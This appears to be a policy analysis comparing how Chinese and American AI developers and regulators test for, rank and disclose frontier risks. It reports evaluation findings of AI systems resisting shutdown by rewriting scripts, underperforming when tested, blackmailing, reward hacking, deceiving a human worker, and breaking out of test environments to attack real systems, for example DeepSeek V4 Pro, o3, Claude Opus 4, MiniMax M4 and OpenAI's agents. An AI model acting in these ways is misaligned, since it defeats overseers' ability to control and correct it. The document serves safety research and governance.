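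The US federal government requires little of AI developers. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' hacking ability, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes the process as voluntary, contested and incomplete. No single agency is clearly in charge of testing models or deciding on their release.

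American universities have ethics boards that review research on human subjects. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge from a study. A board reviewing an experiment with a chatbot would consider whether the volunteers could be harmed, but not what the chatbot might later do to everyone else.

### Review and registration in China

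On paper, China requires an assessment much earlier than the United States does. Under its Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, in force since December 2023, an institution whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee. The committee examines each project before it begins and can approve it, demand changes or reject it. Outside experts must also review the decision for the riskiest projects, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at stake.

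It is less clear how much of this happens in AI laboratories. In August 2025, the industry ministry and other departments published draft ethics measures specifically for AI, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry. The ministry launched a pilot scheme for AI ethics review in May 2026 (周, 2026, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动*), and by late August it was organising trials in several cities (姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). It would have little reason to run trials if ethics review already worked everywhere, so many AI researchers have probably never been through a serious review.

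Registration of public services has more force. Since August 2023, anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks to test for. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", and the others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, breaches of people's rights, and services that are too unreliable for sensitive uses. The provider tests the service with questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must pass.

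These questions test the text a model produces. They would not reveal that a model can break into a company network once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did. The rule also doesn't apply to models that a laboratory uses only internally, so its staff could work with a dangerous model for months before having to follow this procedure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during this kind of internal work.

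ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* explains that the register covers companies that train a model, adapt an open one, or build a product on someone else's, so it is not mainly a list of frontier models. Most staff at these companies could not discover a new frontier danger, even if they filled in the forms carefully.

### Rules for agents

China's regulators are now most concerned about software that acts as well as writes. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, and several agencies issued warnings about it, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. One of them, the Ministry of State Security, titled its guidance "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". In May, the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines in which they told developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines name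 "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

TC260, China's main committee for cybersecurity and AI safety standards, is responsible for a national standard on the security of agents, which is still a draft. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has also published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards. The report mostly concerns problems that users already face, such as leaked data and tools used without permission, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. It also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

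If the eventual standard follows that report, it will require developers to watch for many behaviours that would also give early warning of a loss of control. For example, a developer who protects customers' data by logging every unauthorised use of a tool will also have a record of an agent that tries to escape its test environment.

### Framework 3.0

The broadest Chinese document is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September under the guidance of the internet regulator. It is not law. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a guide that regulators can use as a yardstick when supervising companies, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

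The framework sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, application risks from how people use it, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society, the environment and culture. Loss of human control belongs to the last group, but the earlier section on inherent risks describes related behaviour, in which models obtain resources without permission, deceive the people testing them or hide their real abilities.

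An accompanying box gives examples, which the drafters attribute to industry reports. Some models altered a shutdown script to continue working, and others performed worse on purpose when they detected a test. In another case, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems. This last case matches OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion, which the company had disclosed less than two months before.

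Chinese officials had therefore put the danger on a national list without needing a Chinese laboratory to experience it first. CAICT's January report had also drawn on American results. Its examples of models that resist shutdown or deceive testers include OpenAI's o3, which sabotaged its shutdown in seven of 100 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one test. The people who write China's guidance can take up such findings within months of an American laboratory or tester publishing them, though the exposure explanation may well be right about who sees the behaviour first.

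It is harder to tell whether the guidance changes anyone's work. China Media Project argues that outsiders should measure China's many regulations and promises against its unresolved safety failures. The same test should apply to American policies. OpenAI had a detailed policy when its staff removed the agents' message board without understanding what it was.

China still has no comprehensive AI law. AI Safety in China reports that the October 2025 revision of the country's Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, but this mainly commits the state to support research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. The government announced plans for a broader law in 2023 and later became vaguer about them, although a Foreign Ministry official said in August 2026 that work on legislation was speeding up. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants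 any such law to let the central government suspend the development of extremely dangerous systems, which suggests that its authority to do so is currently unclear.

### How *anquan* shapes the list

Because *anquan* covers both safety and security, a Chinese list of AI risks can include items that English-speaking readers would not expect to find together. Framework 3.0 lists models that deceive testers, models that produce illegal content, and foreign countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software as threats to *anquan*. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had to exclude several topics, such as the physical security of AI facilities, to get close to the English idea of AI safety.

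One advantage of the wide meaning is that a single Chinese assessment can cover theft of a model, attacks on its software and the model's own misbehaviour, which an American safety team may treat as three separate jobs. Framework 3.0 also includes effects on the structure of society, which the American companies' policies largely leave out. China does better than the US if the only measure is whether documents mention harm to society.

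But a company can do a lot of *anquan* work without ever testing for a frontier danger. If the regulator can block a product over a politically sensitive answer, a team with limited time will work on those answers first. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and content rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

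"Control" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum, points out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of AI "loss of control" in the Chinese literature, so it started from the words' ordinary meaning. It distinguishes between a machine failing to operate by the rules and people losing the ability to manage it. A chatbot that breaks its content rules could fit the first description, so a Chinese company might truthfully report testing for loss of control and mean something quite different from what Anthropic would mean.

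Britain and the United States have also moved towards security. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name. Both still test for frontier dangers, so renaming an institute need not change what it looks for. The lists that regulators enforce probably matter more than the institutes' names.

### "Medium-low priority"

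In November 2025, CAICT published an official report that ranked AI risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. This method looks reasonable, but it can put a frontier danger near the bottom. Although CAICT rated the severity of losing control of human-level AI as very high, it ranked this risk "medium-low priority" because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term and the technology immature, according to AI Safety in China. Leaks of data from chatbots in certain industries do less damage but ranked higher, at medium priority, because they are already common. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

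Under this method, a risk gets high priority only once it is likely and the technology is mature. People who judge likelihood from weaker models will therefore rank a new danger lower than people with stronger models would, and may recognize it late even if they reason well. The American policies partly avoid this problem by setting a threshold before a model reaches it. A European code of practice, which several American developers have signed, goes further and requires each company to define at least one level of risk that its model has not yet reached.

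CAICT also found that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods, but that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values. As a Chinese institution, CAICT has little reason to exaggerate Chinese neglect of frontier risks. But in the same report, CAICT also warned that coding models could enable large-scale automated cyberattacks, and it rated two of 15 Chinese coding models as high risk.

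The ranking is now a year old, and CAICT has since widened its own tests. In February 2026 it released a new version of its AI safety benchmark that includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But its record suggests that a danger can be in the benchmark for years without anyone publishing a test of it. The first version, in April 2024, already covered subjects such as power-seeking by models, but in early 2025 CAICT published results only on false answers, as Jeffrey Ding noted in his newsletter ChinAI. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the new list.

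### Whether the state relieves researchers of the task

The visitors to Chinese laboratories met researchers who thought their government could and should stop AI from doing harm. The rules also give this responsibility to those developing AI. Providers must carry out the assessment for registration, institutions must carry out the one for ethics review, and Framework 3.0 calls for firmer enforcement of the responsibilities of everyone involved. Formally, a Chinese developer must check for more kinds of harm than an American one.

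But the state decides what most of those harms are, so the people checking for them have little part in identifying harms, which matters most when a danger is new. Asia Society found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than their own research priority. Someone with that attitude will look carefully for the 31 listed risks but has no professional reason to look for any others.

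Voluntary efforts in China also tend to follow an official outline. CAICT drafted the safety commitments, including one to research frontier safety, that 22 companies had signed by January 2026. One exception is the team of a developer whom Alex Colville met, which wrote its own safety framework for agents that kept hacking websites. It is harder to find a Chinese company that has set itself a threshold for a danger its models have not yet shown.

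Company structure makes this harder still. CAICT observes that large companies usually assign AI safety to one business unit, and that a small department struggles to influence a large group. It also acknowledges that companies find it hard to estimate how likely AI is to take people's jobs or help make biological weapons. American companies must have the same difficulty, but those with a frontier safety policy have at least promised to try to estimate the biological weapons risk.

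American developers have more freedom than Chinese ones to decide which harms to look for and which to leave out. Outside California, little in American law obliges them to look at all. A laboratory whose staff care about frontier dangers can do much more than any Chinese rule demands, while an indifferent one can write a thin policy and comply with it. Differences between companies should therefore be larger in the United States than in China, and the habits of a few conscientious American laboratories are weak evidence of how the others behave.

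State direction could also help China catch up quickly, because a regulator can change every company's list at once. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, argues that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, and gave it more attention as the models approached the frontier. If she is right, exposure affects Chinese researchers partly through their government, which tells them to look for a danger only once it is close.

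Registration offers a way to check this. Framework 3.0 already describes models that deceive testers and hide their abilities, but the standard companies must meet before launch mainly concerns content. If regulators start asking for evidence about deception before they register a service, Chinese laboratories will have to test for it even if their engineers think the subject is overrated.

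## What laboratories test for and publish

Chinese rules mainly require developers to test for content, so each company has largely decided for itself whether to test its models for frontier risks. Outsiders learn about those tests only if someone publishes the results, and until autumn 2026 Chinese companies published very few. The companies may not have tested, may have tested and found nothing, or may have withheld their findings.

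### From a question to a published result

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a feared outcome, such as hackers causing a blackout, which is too broad to test directly. Developers narrow it down by mapping the pathways from a model to the outcome and picking out the points where the model could help an attacker, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. One pathway to a blackout is hacking into a power company, and testers can check whether a model can complete a similar hack on a simulated network. They won't measure a pathway that nobody has thought of, and before July 2026 few people would have listed agents leaving each other messages to cheat on a test.

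The testers then decide when to test. According to METR, company policies typically call for evaluations during training, before release and afterwards. A company that tests only just before release has no test results for the earlier weeks when its own staff were already using the model. The testers also choose the model's tools and computing budget, and whether to switch off its safeguards. Any of these choices can cause them to miss an ability.

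Chance can also lead a laboratory to miss a dangerous capability, because testers often make only a few attempts. Kimi K3 broke into the simulated company network once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10%, another laboratory making ten tries would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no successes, and might then conclude that the model can't do it. With 30 tries, that chance falls to about 4%. Zero successes in ten tries rules out only success rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

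Someone also has to read what the model did, because the score alone can mislead. A refusal can look like inability, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that V4 Pro, DeepSeek's flagship model, often did so on two common tests of misbehaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may treat the situation as a game and behave worse, so testers don't know whether to adjust the score up or down.

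Another problem is that models can take shortcuts in tests. Concordia AI saw V4 Pro search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though it found few outright shortcuts. The US firm Frontier Security described Kimi K3 exploiting a loophole in a test environment. When a model takes a shortcut, testers who record only the score overestimate its ability at the set task and miss the more worrying fact that it gets around limits. In OpenAI's July tests, how the agents got their score was far more important than the score itself. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that the agents reportedly found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

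Moonshot's engineers had Kimi K3 before Frontier Security did, so they had the first chance to see it exploit loopholes. We can't tell from an outside firm's account whether they noticed. If they did, they would have had to decide whether the behaviour was a safety problem or an ordinary bug in the test. An engineer might fix such a bug quickly and not report it.

Finally, the developer decides which results to publish. It may leave one out because it would help attackers, embarrass the company or delay a sale, and readers usually can't tell which.

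### Counting safety reports

SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and AI, counted 857 models that Chinese developers released from 2021 to 15 September 2026. Only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. By the same count, nine models had safety results at launch and 813 had no safety disclosure.

Nine is about 1% of 857 models, while subtracting 813 leaves 44, or about 5%. These figures are consistent if they measure different things. Developers would then have disclosed something about safety for 44 models, published a safety report for about 31 of them, and had test results ready on launch day for nine. The other 22 or so reports would have come later or contained no test results. The figure of nine is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to download a model on the day it comes out.

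We can't tell from any of these figures how many dangerous models went untested. The 857 models counted over less than six years must include many small or specialised ones that nobody would expect to be dangerous. The count also starts before system cards were common anywhere, since OpenAI published its card for GPT-4 only in March 2023. The passages on bias or fake news that Ding and Xiao found in early Chinese papers presumably would not count as safety reports.

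Without a matching count of American models, the 3.6% figure can't show a difference between the countries. A count of every American release would probably also give a low percentage. A company that publishes a system card for its flagship and nothing for nine smaller models would score 10%, however good the card was. Chinese companies often release an open-weight model in many sizes and versions, which would lower their percentage further.

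American laboratories also publish safety information less consistently than their best-known system cards suggest. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between the three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the next group, which included the US companies xAI and Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All five had major gaps in what they disclosed about risk. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and has demanding standards. It also criticised Anthropic for leaving out of its latest risk assessment a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's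 help. Counting safety reports would not reveal this omission.

A fairer comparison would take each company's most capable model in each year and check whether the results of dangerous-capability tests were available on launch day. The three leading American companies would do well, with exceptions such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI and Meta would do worse. At most nine Chinese models could have met this standard by mid-September 2026. The difference between the countries would probably be real, but those three American companies would account for most of it.

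### Tests by Chinese institutes

While Chinese companies were publishing so little, others in China were testing models and publishing the results. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, then told it to replicate. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B produced a separate working copy of itself in 90% of trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B did so in 50%. The team concluded that both had crossed a "red line", although OpenAI and Google had rated their own stronger models at the lowest risk level for self-replication.

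The dispute over this result is about what should count as self-replication. The Fudan models already had their own weights on the machine and permission to use it, so they mostly had to copy files and start a program. To spread against its operators' wishes, a model would also have to get its weights off their machines, obtain computing power elsewhere and keep running once people started looking for it. In 2025, AISI tested these abilities separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench and found that the best models could do many of the steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of spreading this way.

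The Fudan result is good evidence about one component of self-replication but poor evidence that the models could escape. It still counts against the view that Chinese researchers are slow to see danger, because the team worked with models well short of the American frontier and, if it erred, did so by warning too early.

In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran broader tests on about 20 Chinese and Western models in seven areas. Each area had a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable outcomes. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for AI research beyond human control. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed it for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological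 and chemical risks.

Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that these findings "rhyme with" those from Western laboratories. At least one large group in Shanghai looked for much the same dangers as its Western counterparts and reached similar conclusions. This counts against a strong version of the norms explanation, in which Chinese researchers don't look for such dangers.

But it could test only models that outsiders could use, and its reassuring result on hacking was out of date by the following spring, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The laboratory has kept testing, and in a later edition of the study it found that contaminating 1% to 5% of the data was enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects, the kind of finding that doesn't require a frontier model.

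In 2026, another Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan tested five leading open-weight models. According to Thorbecke, it found that the building blocks of losing human control were already appearing and that researchers could measure them. The lesson of the Fudan dispute also applies here, because a model can have several of these building blocks without being able to combine them. The study still shows that Chinese researchers can look for early signs of loss of control in models they can download.

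Concordia AI tracks many models over time and gives each a *risk index* in four areas. In the year covered by an early edition, the highest index recorded so far rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemistry, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every area, even though these models were among the most capable in the world, so the index must give a lot of weight to safeguards. The indices for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models rose early in the year, then fell in some areas.

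Later results were more worrying. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after the monitoring platform's second version launched, it reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from the change of version, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier increases.

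Chinese institutes have been less reliable at keeping such work going. The follow-through on three Chinese safety benchmarks was disappointing, according to a ChinAI review. The three included CAICT's benchmark and Flames, a Chinese-language test of a model's values that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan researchers released in November 2023.

By 2025, engineers in China could read detailed local research, in Chinese, on the dangers of frontier AI. There is less evidence that the companies used it. Most of these institutes tested models after release, when developers had already made their decisions.

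### What changed in autumn 2026

The first clear change in how Chinese companies released their models came on 14 August. Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, including ExploitBench, and worked with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

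The two-week delay gave only brief protection, because anyone could download GLM-5.3 once it ended. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at hacking. Z.ai may have become more cautious since then. When it released GLM 5.4 through its own service in November, it gave no date for the weights and said they would follow "after completing necessary safety hardening", as Willison noted.

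Z.ai's behaviour is some of the best evidence from China for the exposure explanation. The company released GLM-5.2 even though it had known about Mythos Preview since April, but it slowed down when its own staff had a model with strong hacking abilities. Government pressure could also explain the slowdown. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, with options up to barring public release. Z.ai had just attended that meeting, so it might have held back its weights for two weeks whatever its engineers thought of the risk.

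Alibaba's motives are even less clear. According to Thorbecke, the company announced new safeguards for its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. Keeping a model closed stops other people from removing its safeguards, but it also lets the company charge for every use and would please a ministry worried about foreign access. Any of these motives could explain the decision, so it is poor evidence for any one of them.

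Moonshot and Tencent tried to make their models less capable of causing harm. By late October, Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data used to train its Hy4 model. With open-weight models, limiting abilities makes more sense than teaching refusal, because users can remove refusals fairly easily but need data, skill and computing power to add a missing ability. However, it also makes the models less useful to people defending their own networks.

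Reducing Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability may have a second drawback. Engineers who work only with models that are deliberately weak at hacking will see less of what a strong one does, so this sensible precaution could slightly widen the gap in exposure. Moonshot must have measured the ability somehow to know that it had reduced it. If AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on the network that Kimi K3 once broke into, outsiders would know how much of the ability remains.

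Tencent went furthest in what it published. It announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised a system card along with the weights (Tencent, 2026). The 81-page card included independent tests of frontier risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. The safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI worked with Tencent to test the model before its release, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

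In its announcement, Tencent emphasised safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Under scientific research, it wrote that Hy4 was advancing into the next stage of recursive self-improvement and had already optimised the systems used to train smaller models of the same design. Many American safety policies treat that ability as a danger, whereas Tencent presented it as a selling point. Tencent had evidently noticed the ability, since it was advertising it, so the difference lies in how people at the two countries' companies interpret the same result.

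### DeepSeek pays for a test

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test the August version of V4 Pro, and the results came out in late November. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings, and the two had agreed on the fee beforehand. A consultancy that hopes for more commissions still has a reason to favor its client, but these results were not especially flattering to DeepSeek.

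V4 Pro was less capable than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas of dangerous ability tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human baselines on some biology tests and might help with practical laboratory problems or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than those of the April version.

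V4 Pro did worse on control. In tests, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without added guardrails (filters and instructions around the model) and in 12% with them. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so both figures are uncertain, but there is other evidence of similar behaviour. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model able to disable software meant to shut it down and to exploit gaps in monitoring.

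The safeguards were weak against determined attackers. When Concordia AI adapted its attacks to the model's defences, safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads V4 Pro can run it without them. FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier found the built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas, according to Stan. Concordia AI tested the model only through an online connection. An attacker with the weights could retrain it, which would probably remove more of the protection.

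Concordia AI's results fit the exposure explanation for hacking but count against it for loss of control. DeepSeek's engineers had a model that could not attack a live target on its own, so they had less reason for alarm than those at OpenAI. But the same model interfered with its own shutdown often enough that DeepSeek's staff could have found the behaviour by running the test themselves, without outside help.

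Concordia AI published its results more than three months after the August version appeared, too late to affect that version's release, so its timing was worse than Tencent's. The test can still influence the next model, as can the risk policy that DeepSeek published in December. An October issue of Concordia AI's newsletter had already described DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which agents score well without doing a task as intended, and covered a new safety department at ByteDance.

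All of these changes came within about four months, while Chinese models were getting much better at hacking, officials were showing more concern, and American companies were issuing loud warnings. We can't separate these causes by date, but the contents of the disclosures help a little. Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent all acted on hacking, which their own models had become capable of and which also worried the government. Loss of control appears mainly in DeepSeek's commissioned test, and it appears there because an outside organisation that has long cared about it designed the work.

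### Not testing, not finding and not publishing

SemiAnalysis's 813 models without any disclosure probably include examples of all three problems, and each needs a different remedy. A company that doesn't test needs a reason to start. One that tests badly needs better methods, more attempts or a stronger model to compare with its own. Lectures on the importance of safety will achieve little with a company that already has results and needs a safe way to share them.

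There is some direct evidence that companies did not test. Moonshot's technicians told visitors that safety research was "overrated". People in China told Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing and evaluation. But many tests need little computing power, and a chip shortage can't explain why a company would leave a completed test out of its report.

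It is harder to tell from outside whether a developer has failed to find a danger. The best method is for outsiders to test the same model. If they repeatedly find a dangerous ability using modest resources, the developer either missed it through weak testing or knew and kept quiet. If they also find nothing, the model may be harmless, as most of the 857 models probably are. Outside testers can be wrong too, especially after only a few attempts.

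Tencent's system card suggests that some of the earlier silence was due to tests going unpublished. A company can't easily produce an 81-page card and arrange for outside firms to test a model unless it already has people with experience in this work, so Tencent had probably been testing for some time before anyone outside saw the results. Chinese developers also talk to regulators informally, so officials may have seen results that the public has not.

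American companies also have unpublished findings. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of the cryptographic weaknesses they found, and OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced it. An American laboratory that publishes a lot may also withhold a lot, because it runs many more tests and has stronger unreleased models to test. The amount a company publishes is therefore a poor measure of what share of its findings it has disclosed.

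Developers could easily make it clearer what they have left unpublished by listing every dangerous-capability test they ran on a model, with the number of attempts, the budget and the safeguards in place, and marking the results they are withholding. Readers would then know, for example, whether a laboratory had tested for hacking ten times with a small budget or not at all, even if the outcome stayed secret. Outsiders could also ask each company to name the most capable version it had tested, which would show whether its published results covered the models its own staff were using.

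## Whether the delay in noticing risks matches the capability gap

If exposure to capable models fully explains when laboratories respond to a danger, a Chinese laboratory should respond about when its own models reach the ability that worried the Americans. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, so Chinese responses should come roughly that long after American ones, and a longer delay would need another cause.

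The table gives publication or announcement dates because outsiders rarely learn when staff first noticed a problem. It covers a few well-documented cases, which illustrate the test but can't settle the question.

| What they did | American case | Chinese case | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published outside tests of a company's new model | OpenAI, GPT-4, March 2023 | Tencent, Hy4, 20 November 2026 | 44 months |
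| Held back or weakened a model that was good at hacking | Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 | 4 months |
| | | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 24 October 2026 | 6½ months |
| | | Tencent, Hy4, 4 November 2026 | 7 months |
| Reported that a model under test had attacked real systems | OpenAI, 21 July 2026 | MiniMax, M4, by 8 December 2026 | 4½ months |
| Published a test of whether models can copy themselves | OpenAI, GPT-4, March 2023 | Fudan University, December 2024 | 21 months |

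### Outside testing took 44 months

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in it and described their work in the model's system card. A team from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without help. The early versions couldn't, but in one exercise the model claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

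OpenAI had therefore arranged a test for an ability its model turned out not to have. That looks more like a habit of checking than a reaction to something alarming, so the American case fits the norms explanation better than the exposure explanation.

Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November 2026 but published the safety card with the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). If Chinese models took 14 months to reach GPT-4's level, the longest lag in the range, they reached it by about May 2024. That leaves 30 months in which a Chinese company could have arranged similar tests of a similar model, and lack of exposure can't explain that part of the delay.

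The 44-month delay depends on what counts as a response. Tencent's card was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks, which is a demanding standard. The delay is shorter if we also count companies' own test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found nine earlier releases with results by launch day among the nine leading Chinese companies it covered. Companies may also have run tests they never published, so the delay in testing could be much shorter than 44 months.

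### Hacking took four to seven months

Chinese companies responded much faster to hacking risks. Z.ai delayed releasing its model's weights, Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability, and Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content (Reuters, *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, 2026). All three acted within seven months of the Mythos Preview announcement. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, so the companies' response times closely match the capability gap.

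Moonshot is the best-documented of the three. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on the British and American hacking tests, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new simulated networks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). No open-weight model had done this before. Moonshot announced its restriction with the model that brought it to within about four months of US developers, as the exposure explanation predicts.

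But Moonshot probably made the decision earlier. The company said it had removed hacking material from the training data and from the tasks the model practised on, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It must have decided this before or during training, when nobody could yet test the finished model. Its engineers may have been extrapolating from Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes had just tested, or acting on what they had read about Mythos. If so, they noticed the danger sooner than the announcement suggests, and perhaps before they had a model that fully posed it.

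Release schedules also make the match less impressive. Companies tend to announce restrictions when they launch a model. After April, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so its delay was always likely to be about three months or about six and a half. The range for the capability gap, four to 14 months, is wide enough that many responses unrelated to exposure would fall within it.

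Moonshot noticed the danger on time but did not remove it. On its own hacking benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restricted model still did better than its predecessor and matched Mythos 5 in the British tests. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company slightly behind the frontier can meet that aim and still give everyone an ability that, a few months earlier, was available only from a company that could withdraw access.

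### MiniMax sees it first-hand

The clearest Chinese example of first-hand experience comes from MiniMax. The company said that during training and tests, its new M4 model had broken published cryptographic schemes with no publicly known breaks. M4 had also combined several software flaws to escape its isolated environment and attack the company's own systems, as Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. MiniMax strengthened its defences in response. It left some abilities out of the public version and offered them separately to a few approved research institutions in China.

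Both findings resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI had reported in July. Ma's article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible. Reporting that a model can break cryptography also helps advertise it. The finding that the model attacked its own company's infrastructure is more believable, because a company gains less from admitting this.

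MiniMax says its staff recognised an attack on their own systems as a danger and acted on it. This supports Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers would feel these risks once their models were strong enough. It also counts against a strong version of the norms explanation, in which Chinese engineers would see such behaviour and treat it as an ordinary bug. But an attack that threatens the company itself is hard to overlook, so a danger that falls only on outsiders would test their norms better.

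### Fudan warned early

The Fudan researchers' December 2024 report that two open-weight models could copy themselves fits neither pattern. It came 21 months after the GPT-4 system card, a delay longer than the capability gap. But the models they tested were much weaker than the best American models, so the researchers had not been waiting for a stronger one.

Fudan was not among the last to raise this alarm even though it lacked the strongest model, which suggests that noticing a risk does not depend on having one. Its work also shows that some Chinese researchers do look for such dangers. The team needed only a question it could test and models that anyone could download. Its members also worked at a university, where a frightening result leads to a paper rather than a product delay.

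### Companies in the same country differ

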